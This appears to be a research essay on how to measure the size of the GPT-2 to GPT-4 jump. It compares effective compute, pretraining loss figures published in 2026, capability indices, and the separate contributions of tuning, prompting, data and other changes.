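Effective compute is clearly the best way to add up inputs, because a developer can improve a model by buying more chips or by finding better methods, and raw compute leaves out the methods. This omission matters more now than it did during the original jump. Based on the older trend, better methods supplied about a third of the OOMs in the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, whereas *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that they now account for around 60% or 80% of overall progress.

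Effective compute also has a testable definition, unlike the comparison with schoolchildren. A laboratory could train models of several sizes with its 2023 method and extrapolate how much compute that method would need to match its 2026 model. This becomes hard when the methods are very different. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new model's level, no amount of compute would be enough, so effective compute is undefined.

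Economists have a similar problem with inflation. The change in prices over forty years depends on whether they price the goods people bought at the start or at the end. Many statistical agencies therefore measure the change over short periods, when the two sets of goods are similar, and multiply the results. Davidson's account of how companies measure their progress suggests that effective compute could be measured the same way. The total would still depend on the path of development, because a new method would count only for its value at the scale where developers adopted it, but everyone who used the same intermediate comparisons would get the same number.

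Outsiders don't have those links for GPT-2 to GPT-4 because they don't know how loss fell with compute for each method OpenAI used between 2019 and 2022. The 5.5 OOMs from the historical trend is a sensible central estimate, but adding the ranges for raw compute and methods gives a range of 3.9 to 7.6 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs by the end of 2027 would be more than a full second jump at the low end of that range and about two-thirds of one at the high end.

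## How large are the jumps in prediction loss?

The loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, changed little over most of the next three years, and then dropped steeply in 2026 to about 0.15 below GPT-4's level. No published series reaches back to GPT-2.

More chips and better methods both lower prediction loss, so it reflects their combined effect without anyone having to convert methods into an equivalent amount of compute, as effective compute requires. Loss also has no floor effect, since even a very weak model gives the right token some probability.

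### A small worked example

If a model gives probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10% to the next three tokens in a text, the penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.07. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the same calculation for OpenAI's figures, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Here it is 2.9, so the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 2.9 tokens.

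Very different improvements can lower the average loss by the same amount. Suppose one token in every hundred is hard, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token in those cases from 1% to 50%. The loss falls by 0.04. It would fall by the same amount if the model raised the probability of every correct token by a relative 4%, for example from 50% to 52%. The first change might turn broken programs into working ones, while few users would notice the second.

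### Why equal steps in compute buy smaller falls

In the scaling law L = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, A/*N*^α is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and B/*D*^β is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla team fitted this formula to its own models and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

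With α at 0.34, ten times as many parameters removes 54% of the second term, however large the model already is. Because the term shrinks each time, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. The table shows the loss that the formula gives at the three models' estimated compute and at a hundred times GPT-4's, assuming the developer divides compute optimally between model size and data.

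| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^21 (GPT-2) | 0.52 | 2.21 | |
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 0.27 | 1.96 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 0.14 | 1.83 | 0.13 |
| 2.1 × 10^27 | 0.07 | 1.76 | 0.07 |

These figures show the pattern, though the real models' losses differ because OpenAI used different text and divided its compute differently. Each step uses roughly a hundred times as much compute and removes about half of the remaining loss above the floor, so each drop is about half the size of the one before.

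Progress therefore halves with every generation if a forecaster measures it by plain differences in loss, but stays the same size if they use the logarithm of the loss above the floor. Time horizons leave the same choice between differences and ratios, but for loss, the logarithmic method also requires knowing the floor, which nobody can observe directly. The formula also doesn't show how much ability a given fall in loss brings.

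### Loss depends on the text and the tokenizer

Some texts are harder to predict than others, so a loss is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. The size of a jump also depends on the text. The papers that introduced GPT-2 and GPT-3 both report perplexity on two datasets. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5 on Penn Treebank and from 8.6 to 3.0 on the final words of LAMBADA's passages.

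| Text | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, per word | 3.58 | 3.02 | 0.56 |
| LAMBADA, final word only | 2.16 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

The same jump is nearly twice as large on LAMBADA as on the other text. LAMBADA consists of passages whose last word people can guess only after reading the whole passage, and larger models are much better at using distant context.

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss. Suppose a model's penalties on a piece of code add up to 910 over 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.91. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into 970 slightly longer tokens, and the new model predicts the code equally well, the penalties still add up to 910 but the loss is 0.94. Dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens removes this effect.

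No such correction can account for differences in training data. A model that has read a lot of code will predict code well, even if it is no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did not compare models by their loss on a fixed text. They trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If something similar holds for large models, most of the recent improvement in pretraining has come from better data, which makes loss on any one text hard to interpret.

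### Does any series run from GPT-2 to GPT-4?

OpenAI's published figures start at GPT-3.5. The closest thing to a longer series is the curve in the GPT-4 technical report, which OpenAI fitted to predict GPT-4's loss. The models used to fit it had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, slightly less than the estimate for GPT-2, so the curve covers the full range of compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But OpenAI built all of these models with GPT-4's methods, so the curve shows the effect of extra compute without the effects of other changes between 2019 and 2022.

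The comparisons in the table above can't be joined to OpenAI's later figures either, because the older ones are for newspaper text and stories and the newer ones are for code. OpenAI could fill the gap with little compute by running GPT-2 on the same code. But GPT-2 learned from web pages linked from Reddit, and it would probably do so badly on code that the jump would look larger than it was on ordinary prose.

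### OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for an unnamed later model, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) reports the same values. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14.

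Between the last two, the loss stayed flat for a long time. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, was the exception. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 it was far lower.

The drop in loss from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model is larger than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 however we measure it, but how much larger depends on the loss floor, which is unknown.

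| How one counts | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the 0.76 model | Second drop compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.9 times as large |
| Logarithm, floor at 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.1 times as large |
| Logarithm, floor at 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 2.6 times as large |
| Logarithm, floor at 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 3.2 times as large |

Pachocki writes of models entering a range of 0.68 to 0.70. If he is right about the future, the floor can't be much higher than 0.65, so the second drop is probably two to three times as large as the first. That estimate is fairly narrow compared with the ranges from test scores and time horizons, but it is for the wrong jump, since GPT-3.5 was already most of the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

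#### The case for loss as the main measure

Pachocki argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large dataset. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is 1.31 bits per token and the later model's loss of 0.76 is 1.10, so the later model could compress OpenAI's code into a file about a sixth smaller.

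He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure and to agree on limits that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI has caught up. He says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is the main weakness of Pachocki's second argument. Researchers can match losses to achievements after the fact, but knowing that a loss of 0.76 matches research mathematics doesn't let them predict which abilities will appear at 0.69.

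The evidence that a lower loss goes with better test scores is much better. "Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" compared models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same data with the same tokenizer. Models with equal losses got about equal scores, whatever their size. Within one family, loss seems to capture nearly all of the effect that size and training length have on scores. Raschka also finds it fascinating how well loss still matches models' perceived performance, though he stresses that it measures how well a model predicts, not whether it completes tasks.

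The best evidence for models from different developers comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model, corrected for tokenizers, and used that loss and the release date to predict the finished model's ECI score. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

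Among models with equal base losses, ECI still rose with later release dates, by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (range 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily carries over to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and 19 models over 18 months is a small sample.

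### How fast did loss fall in 2026?

Two days after Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fits two straight lines to the losses of the released models among the 13 that OpenAI had measured. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Another fall as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and six months at the later one.

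The exact multiple is not very informative. METR puts it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide partly because the earlier slope is close to zero, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives an unstable answer. The earlier trend line also obscures an uneven decline, most of which came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

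#### Could the fall be a measurement error?

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own internal code. In the discussion that Lockwood transcribes, the GPT-4.5 team explained that it uses this code because it has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it in training. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

Critics raise three more specific objections:

- **Tokenizer.** OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens for the same code, an uncorrected series would hide a real improvement of about 0.03. That could explain part of the flat stretch. It can't explain the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which shared a tokenizer, and it would explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.
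- **Sample size.** OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase thinks this possible but unlikely. A small sample would be a larger problem if the models were scored on different samples. Here every model gets the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all the losses together.
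- **Code.** Ord also points out that developers now train their models more heavily on code, which would lower the loss on code faster than the loss on other text. Ivanov's data offer some reassurance. He measured losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous set, and the three agreed closely enough that his main result hardly changed. But his models are all from 2025 and 2026, and none of them is OpenAI's unreleased work.

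None of these seems large enough to erase a fall of 0.15, though a heavier focus on code could well have exaggerated it.

#### Acceleration or catching up?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), thinks the fall is real but misleading, and argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model known internally as Spud as two years of research arriving at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, very close to the point where METR's line bends. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and used computing power that it couldn't exploit before.

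On this account, a forecaster should average over both the flat and steep stretches. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its later one.

Anthropic's figures partly support both sides. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Delays at OpenAI can't explain a speedup at Anthropic. But METR thinks the companies may differ partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as gw's account would predict. Catching up probably explains much of OpenAI's steep fall, but perhaps not all of it.

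Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, not their levels, as *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) notes. Even comparing slopes requires some caution, because the same improvement can lower loss by different amounts on different texts, as it did on Penn Treebank and LAMBADA.

### Where loss and capability scores disagree

Loss and the combined test scores sped up at different times.

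| Period | Loss of OpenAI's base models | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | nearly flat | rising about 8 points a year |
| Mid-2024 to the end of 2025 | nearly flat, except for GPT-4.5 | rising about 15 points a year |
| 2026 | falling about seven times as fast as in 2022 to 2025 | no new bend |

METR's own capability index shows no bend in early 2026 either, according to Techkoll. METR had some reason to expect one, because it thinks loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

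The speedup in 2024 poses the opposite problem for loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the speedup came mainly from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast just when reasoning models appeared, while the loss of its base models stayed the same. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024, but they too began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Since the mismatch between scores and loss appears within one company, differences between companies can't be the cause.

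The two measures conflict because they rank the models in different orders, which renumbering either scale cannot change. Bends alone would not prove a conflict, because renumbering could create or remove them. Kaplan compares losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. The values in this table come from oaoage.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
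| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is better than o3 by loss and 12 points worse by AECI, so loss and AECI are measuring at least partly different things.

The other rows show that loss reflects little of the recent progress. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and AECI rose by 22 points. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites the same pair and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

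Loss is a property of the base model and doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, so this disagreement isn't really a fault in the measurement. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers doesn't lower the loss either. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, which makes them a fairer pair for judging pretraining. The measures agree on this pair, as GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores 10 points higher.

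Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it alone as a limit on progress because that would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Developers could also change the measured loss by changing how they train a model or format the test text. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that gave the letter Z zero probability would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, however capable it was otherwise.

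#### METR's explanation

On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for why progress on the test scores did not speed up when progress on loss did. They published it in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models differ both in the strength of the base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Models can use output tokens flexibly on ECI and METR's index, so an improvement in either could raise the scores, while loss measures only the strength of the base model.

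Some invented numbers show how this could produce the pattern. Suppose that in 2025 stronger base models added 1 point to the index and better use of tokens added 14. In 2026, stronger base models added 8 points and better use of tokens added 7. The index rises by 15 points in both years, so the trend doesn't bend, even though the contribution from pretraining grew eightfold.

Researchers could test METR's hypothesis fairly easily by making every model answer immediately, without reasoning first. If the hypothesis is right, the speedup of 2024 should mostly disappear and one should appear in 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some indirect support. It found a speedup around the arrival of reasoning models on other measures, but none on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement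 learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. The support is only indirect because the test limits attempts and tools, not the length of a model's reasoning.

One simpler possibility is that too few models have appeared since the loss began to fall quickly for a bend in ECI to be detectable yet. Another is that developers need several months to get the most out of a new base model. In either case, test scores would speed up later, whereas under METR's explanation they could keep rising at the old rate.

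Whichever is right, the jumps between generations have very different sizes when measured by loss than when measured by the combined scores. By Ho and colleagues' scores, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one before it. By loss, OpenAI's models were still close to GPT-4's level when GPT-5.2 came out, so the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 almost disappears, and the large jump comes a year later.

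## How many different changes does the jump bundle together?

At least six things changed between GPT-2 and GPT-4 besides scale: the training data, the context length (how much text the model can take in at once), instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), image input, and the way people prompt the model. Some of these don't affect pretraining loss, which is partly why models with equal loss can differ widely in ability. Forecasters who expect another jump of the same size have to assume that these changes will happen again or that others will take their place.

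### What changed, and what OpenAI disclosed

| Change | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Undisclosed for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40 gigabytes of web text | 300 billion tokens | public and licensed data, mostly from before September 2021 | amount, sources and selection |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | about 2,000 tokens | about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens | how OpenAI extended it |
| Instruction tuning | none | none at release | yes | the examples, and how many |
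| RLHF | none | none at release | yes | amount of feedback, most of the method |
| Image input | none | none | yes | the images and the method |
| Prompting | mostly the task alone | worked examples | worked examples, sometimes with step-by-step reasoning | little, since OpenAI published sample prompts |

Most of these changes came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2 that people prompted differently, while the step to GPT-4 also added fine-tuning, human feedback and image input. The two steps each increased compute about a hundredfold but included very different sets of changes.

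*From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a 2026 review of the GPT series, credits OpenAI with setting a precedent in 2023 by publishing GPT-4's limitations alongside its scores. OpenAI disclosed much less about what produced those scores, withholding the model's size, architecture, compute, training method and the way it built the dataset.

The changes in the bundle also depend on which version of GPT-4 one means. *Situational Awareness* gives the context length at release as 32,000 tokens. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-4*, gives 8,192 and lists image input as unsupported.

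Image input is the easiest change to isolate, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams with and without it. The bar exam score was 298 out of 400 either way. On the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, images raised the score from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, images lowered the score from 36 to 30 out of 150. Most other results were the same or nearly the same. The comparison probably understates what images add, since OpenAI described the pictures in words for the free-response questions in both conditions. Image input also lets a model work with photographs, a new kind of task that the exam scores don't capture.

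### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

The best evidence on tuning comes from an experiment on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, kept GPT-3's architecture and changed only the training that came after pretraining. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. They trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
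2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate model to predict the rankings.
3. They used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that the second one scored highly.

InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, was built at three sizes. People preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred the tuned model 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks that called for using only a supplied text (21% against 41%).

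People's preference for InstructGPT doesn't show that tuning is worth a hundredfold increase in size. Reinforcement learning trained the model specifically to produce answers people prefer, and it made the model worse on some public tests, including HellaSwag, until the researchers mixed pretraining text back in. But contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of a few people.

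Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the base model, which averaged 73.7%, and to the post-trained model, which averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed a lot in both directions (chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, while microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%), though some of that is noise because each exam had so few questions. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability comes mostly from pretraining.

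That seems right for these exams, but the design favoured the base model. Every prompt included worked examples with explanations, which showed the model how to behave in an exam, much of what tuning teaches. OpenAI says it couldn't compare the two models fairly on free-response questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came from RLHF. On METR's tasks, the original post-training raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 20%.

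So the same change to the same model produced a gain of 0.3 points on one set of tests and a fourfold improvement on another. Any single figure for post-training's contribution to the jump depends on which tasks the forecaster chooses.

### Expressing the changes as compute

Forecasters can convert these gains into compute, just as they can with better pretraining methods, by asking how much extra pretraining would have achieved the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They estimated the gains from other researchers' published results, often as lower bounds, and ran no new experiments.

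| Technique | Gain where it helped most | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26-fold, on a set of language tests | about 2-fold on two other tests |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 67-fold, on joining letters from words | under 9-fold on several tests |
| Access to tools such as a calculator and search | over 20-fold, on facts and arithmetic | none on translation |
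| Extra training on cleaned scientific papers | over 67-fold, on hard mathematics | about 5-fold on easier tests |
| Instruction tuning and RLHF | over 3,900-fold, on following instructions | none on many language tests |

A 3,900-fold gain is 3.6 orders of magnitude, almost as much as the whole rise in raw compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But the figure is shaky. It is the product of a 30-fold gain and a 130-fold gain, while in a footnote in the same paper the first factor is 4 instead of 30, and the product is 520.

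Gains can also look enormous because extra compute barely helps on a particular test. For the cleaned scientific papers, a simple extrapolation gave a 1,700-fold gain on competition mathematics, or 1,200,000-fold when the model also answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. They also warn that researchers tend to publish results from tests on which their technique does well, and they found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

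Overall, they judge that such techniques can bring improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pretraining. That would add substantially to a jump of about 5.5 orders of magnitude, but the two figures can't simply be summed, because most of these techniques help only with some tasks, while more pretraining helps with almost everything. The techniques also add little to a count of raw compute, since the additional training typically uses less than 1% of the original run's compute.

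### Practice on the kind of question in the test

Better training data is the hardest of the changes to pin down, because a model can improve on a test by practising the same kind of question, without ever having seen the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of recent progress this explains. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Then they fitted the formula

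A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is the score and C is the pretraining compute. Scores start to rise above the guessing rate r at the point c, and then rise at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the test of school math word problems.

Next they trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, and the difference between the groups disappeared. As a check, they trained only some of the older models on the practice questions. This created a gap much like the original one, which also disappeared once all the models had been trained on them.

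A further experiment suggests that the newer models didn't know more than older models trained with the same compute. On HellaSwag and a science test called ARC, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers checked which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation. They pulled ahead when the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options, so the newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions there.

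After the correction, the apparent advance since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size. This result needs two qualifications. Many of the newer models are smaller and were trained on more text, so they matched older models at equal training compute but cost much less to run. Also, a model trained on school mathematics does get better at it, although the gain may not carry over to anything else.

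#### Does this apply to GPT-4?

The 56 models don't include GPT-4, so the sixfold figure can't be applied to it, but OpenAI did train GPT-4 on part of the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. OpenAI reported GSM8K scores of 92.0% for GPT-4 and 57.1% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's prompts also included step-by-step reasoning, while OpenAI lists only worked examples for GPT-3.5. The 35-point gap therefore reflects a stronger model, practice on similar problems and a better prompt. OpenAI recommends treating GPT-4's score as partway between a true test of general ability and the result of training for that one test.

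Later work has mostly tried to detect copied questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that outsiders can't measure it without access to the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) did check its own data, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This is good practice, but a search for copied or reworded questions isn't designed to detect training on thousands of different questions of the same type, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect matters more.

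The step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3 also mixes several causes. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, the best scores were 32% for o1 and 88% for o3. But Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) notes that OpenAI had tuned o3, but not o1, for these puzzles. The most expensive o3 setting also used over 1,000 times as much computing per puzzle as the cheapest o1 setting. OpenAI published no results for the two models at equal cost, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from a better model.

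### Why the jump can't be divided into shares

Even perfect data on every change wouldn't show how much each contributed. Suppose tuning raises a small model's score on some test from 10 to 15, and a large model's from 30 to 70. Going from the small untuned model to the large tuned one adds 60 points, of which tuning accounts for 5 if it is applied before the increase in size and 40 if it is applied after.

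| Order of counting | Gain from tuning | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|
| Tune the model, then enlarge it | 5 (from 10 to 15) | 55 (from 15 to 70) |
| Enlarge the model, then tune it | 40 (from 30 to 70) | 20 (from 10 to 30) |

Tuning alone adds 5 points and size alone adds 20, but doing both adds 60. Tuning therefore adds 5 points without the increase in size and 40 with it. The extra 35 points require both changes, so they can't be divided between tuning and size, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and height.

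Real changes interact like this too. Davidson and colleagues report that larger models often gain more from post-training, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. Other changes partly replace each other. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so tuning appears to add less if prompting is counted first.

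Researchers usually publish results for only one order of adding changes. The developers of AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, added six improvements one at a time to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. The last improvement, a way of choosing among candidate solutions, lowered that share by 0.2 percentage points. It might have looked useful if they had added it first.

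A standard remedy is to average each change's contribution over all possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value. In the example, tuning gets (5 + 40)/2 = 22.5 points and size gets 37.5. The shares add up to 60, and no change gets extra credit for coming last. But the result still depends on what counts as one change. Suppose tuning has two parts, written answers and human rankings, and neither raises the score without the other. If we count three changes instead of two, size gets 31.7 points and the two parts of tuning together get 28.3, even though the models and their scores are the same.

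The units also affect how much of the jump is attributed to tuning. Depending on the order, tuning accounts for between 8% and 67% of the jump when it is measured in percentage points, and between 15% and 56% when it is measured in log-odds.

This calculation can't be done for the actual jump. The six changes plus scale make seven, which can be made in 5,040 different orders. Averaging over those orders would require scores for 128 versions of the model, one for each combination of old and new, and OpenAI has published results for only a few.

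A forecaster may need a number other than the average. A developer who already has the large model and wants to know what tuning will add should use 40, not 22.5. Neither figure applies to a still larger model.

### Gains that come only once

Some of the changes can't happen again. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot only once, and once a model follows nearly every instruction, more of that training adds little. Davidson and colleagues suspect that having a model generate many answers and submit the most common one is another "one time" gain, since there may not be a much better way to choose. They expect more from techniques with room to grow, such as a wider range of tools and better training data. Context length has grown repeatedly, from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a longer context stops helping once it holds everything relevant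 to the task.

Extrapolating from one jump to the next assumes that the whole bundle of changes will repeat. Suppose a jump of 6 units took four years, with 4 units from repeatable changes and 2 from changes that can happen only once. At the same pace, the repeatable changes will add 4 units in the next four years, so the next full jump will take six years. Someone who assumed that everything would repeat would expect it two years too early. Nobody knows the actual split, partly because it depends on the order in which the changes are counted.

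A one-time change can also keep helping as models grow, like the pretraining methods whose advantage increases with scale. In the tuning example, the same technique raised the small model's score by 5 points and the large model's by 40.

Growth in raw compute can't be repeated endlessly either. In an addendum to his forecast, Aschenbrenner calls the present "a huge scaleup reaping one-time gains this decade". A company can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion, but the world economy is too small for it to repeat that increase. Chipmakers can move from 64-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, but they will soon be unable to reduce the number of bits further. He thinks "unhobblings", the changes that let models use abilities they already have, are probably finite too. He still expects these gains to last long enough for a second jump by the end of 2027.

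### Do new methods arrive at a steady rate?

The best reply to this worry is that every period has had its own one-time gains. Chat tuning can't happen twice, but something else may come next, so the total could grow steadily even if no single part does. Aschenbrenner says that individual discoveries look random but the long-run trend is a straight line. His best data are for ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in pictures. From 2012 to 2021, researchers cut the compute needed for a given result on it by about half an order of magnitude a year, and it took more than one method to keep that up.

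He also named longer thinking as a likely successor to chat tuning. In 2024, models could productively use only a few hundred tokens to think about a problem, and he argued that a little reinforcement learning might let them use millions, or four orders of magnitude more. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking could replace one order of magnitude more training. At that rate, four orders of magnitude more thinking would equal about three more of pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A few months later, OpenAI introduced o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering.

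So subtracting the one-time changes without allowing for replacements would be a mistake. Whether the replacements will be as large is much less certain. The ImageNet trend measures compute savings on a single test, and there is no comparable long series for tuning, tools and prompting. Davidson and colleagues suggest building one by tracking the compute-equivalent gain of the best available techniques over time. Aschenbrenner himself expects discoveries to slow once money and talent stop growing so quickly.

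If the bundle does grow steadily, a forecaster should estimate its yearly growth rate from as many years as possible. GPT-2 to GPT-4 would then be one four-year sample from a longer trend, and a rather unusual one, because it includes the only time OpenAI's flagship went from a text predictor to an assistant.

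## Can the jump be stated in human terms?

Aschenbrenner's description of the jump, from preschooler to smart high-schooler, is easy to grasp and doesn't need a test that every model can take. It also puts the models in the right order. According to Situational Awareness, GPT-2 could barely count to five, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated programs. But these ages are one person's impressions, and OpenAI's leaders had different ones. Digital Trends reported the ages given by Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, and BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported Altman's.

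| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | preschooler | elementary schooler | smart high-schooler | PhD-level expert |
| Murati (2024) | | toddler | smart high-schooler | PhD level |
| Altman (2025) | | high-school student | college student | PhD-level expert |

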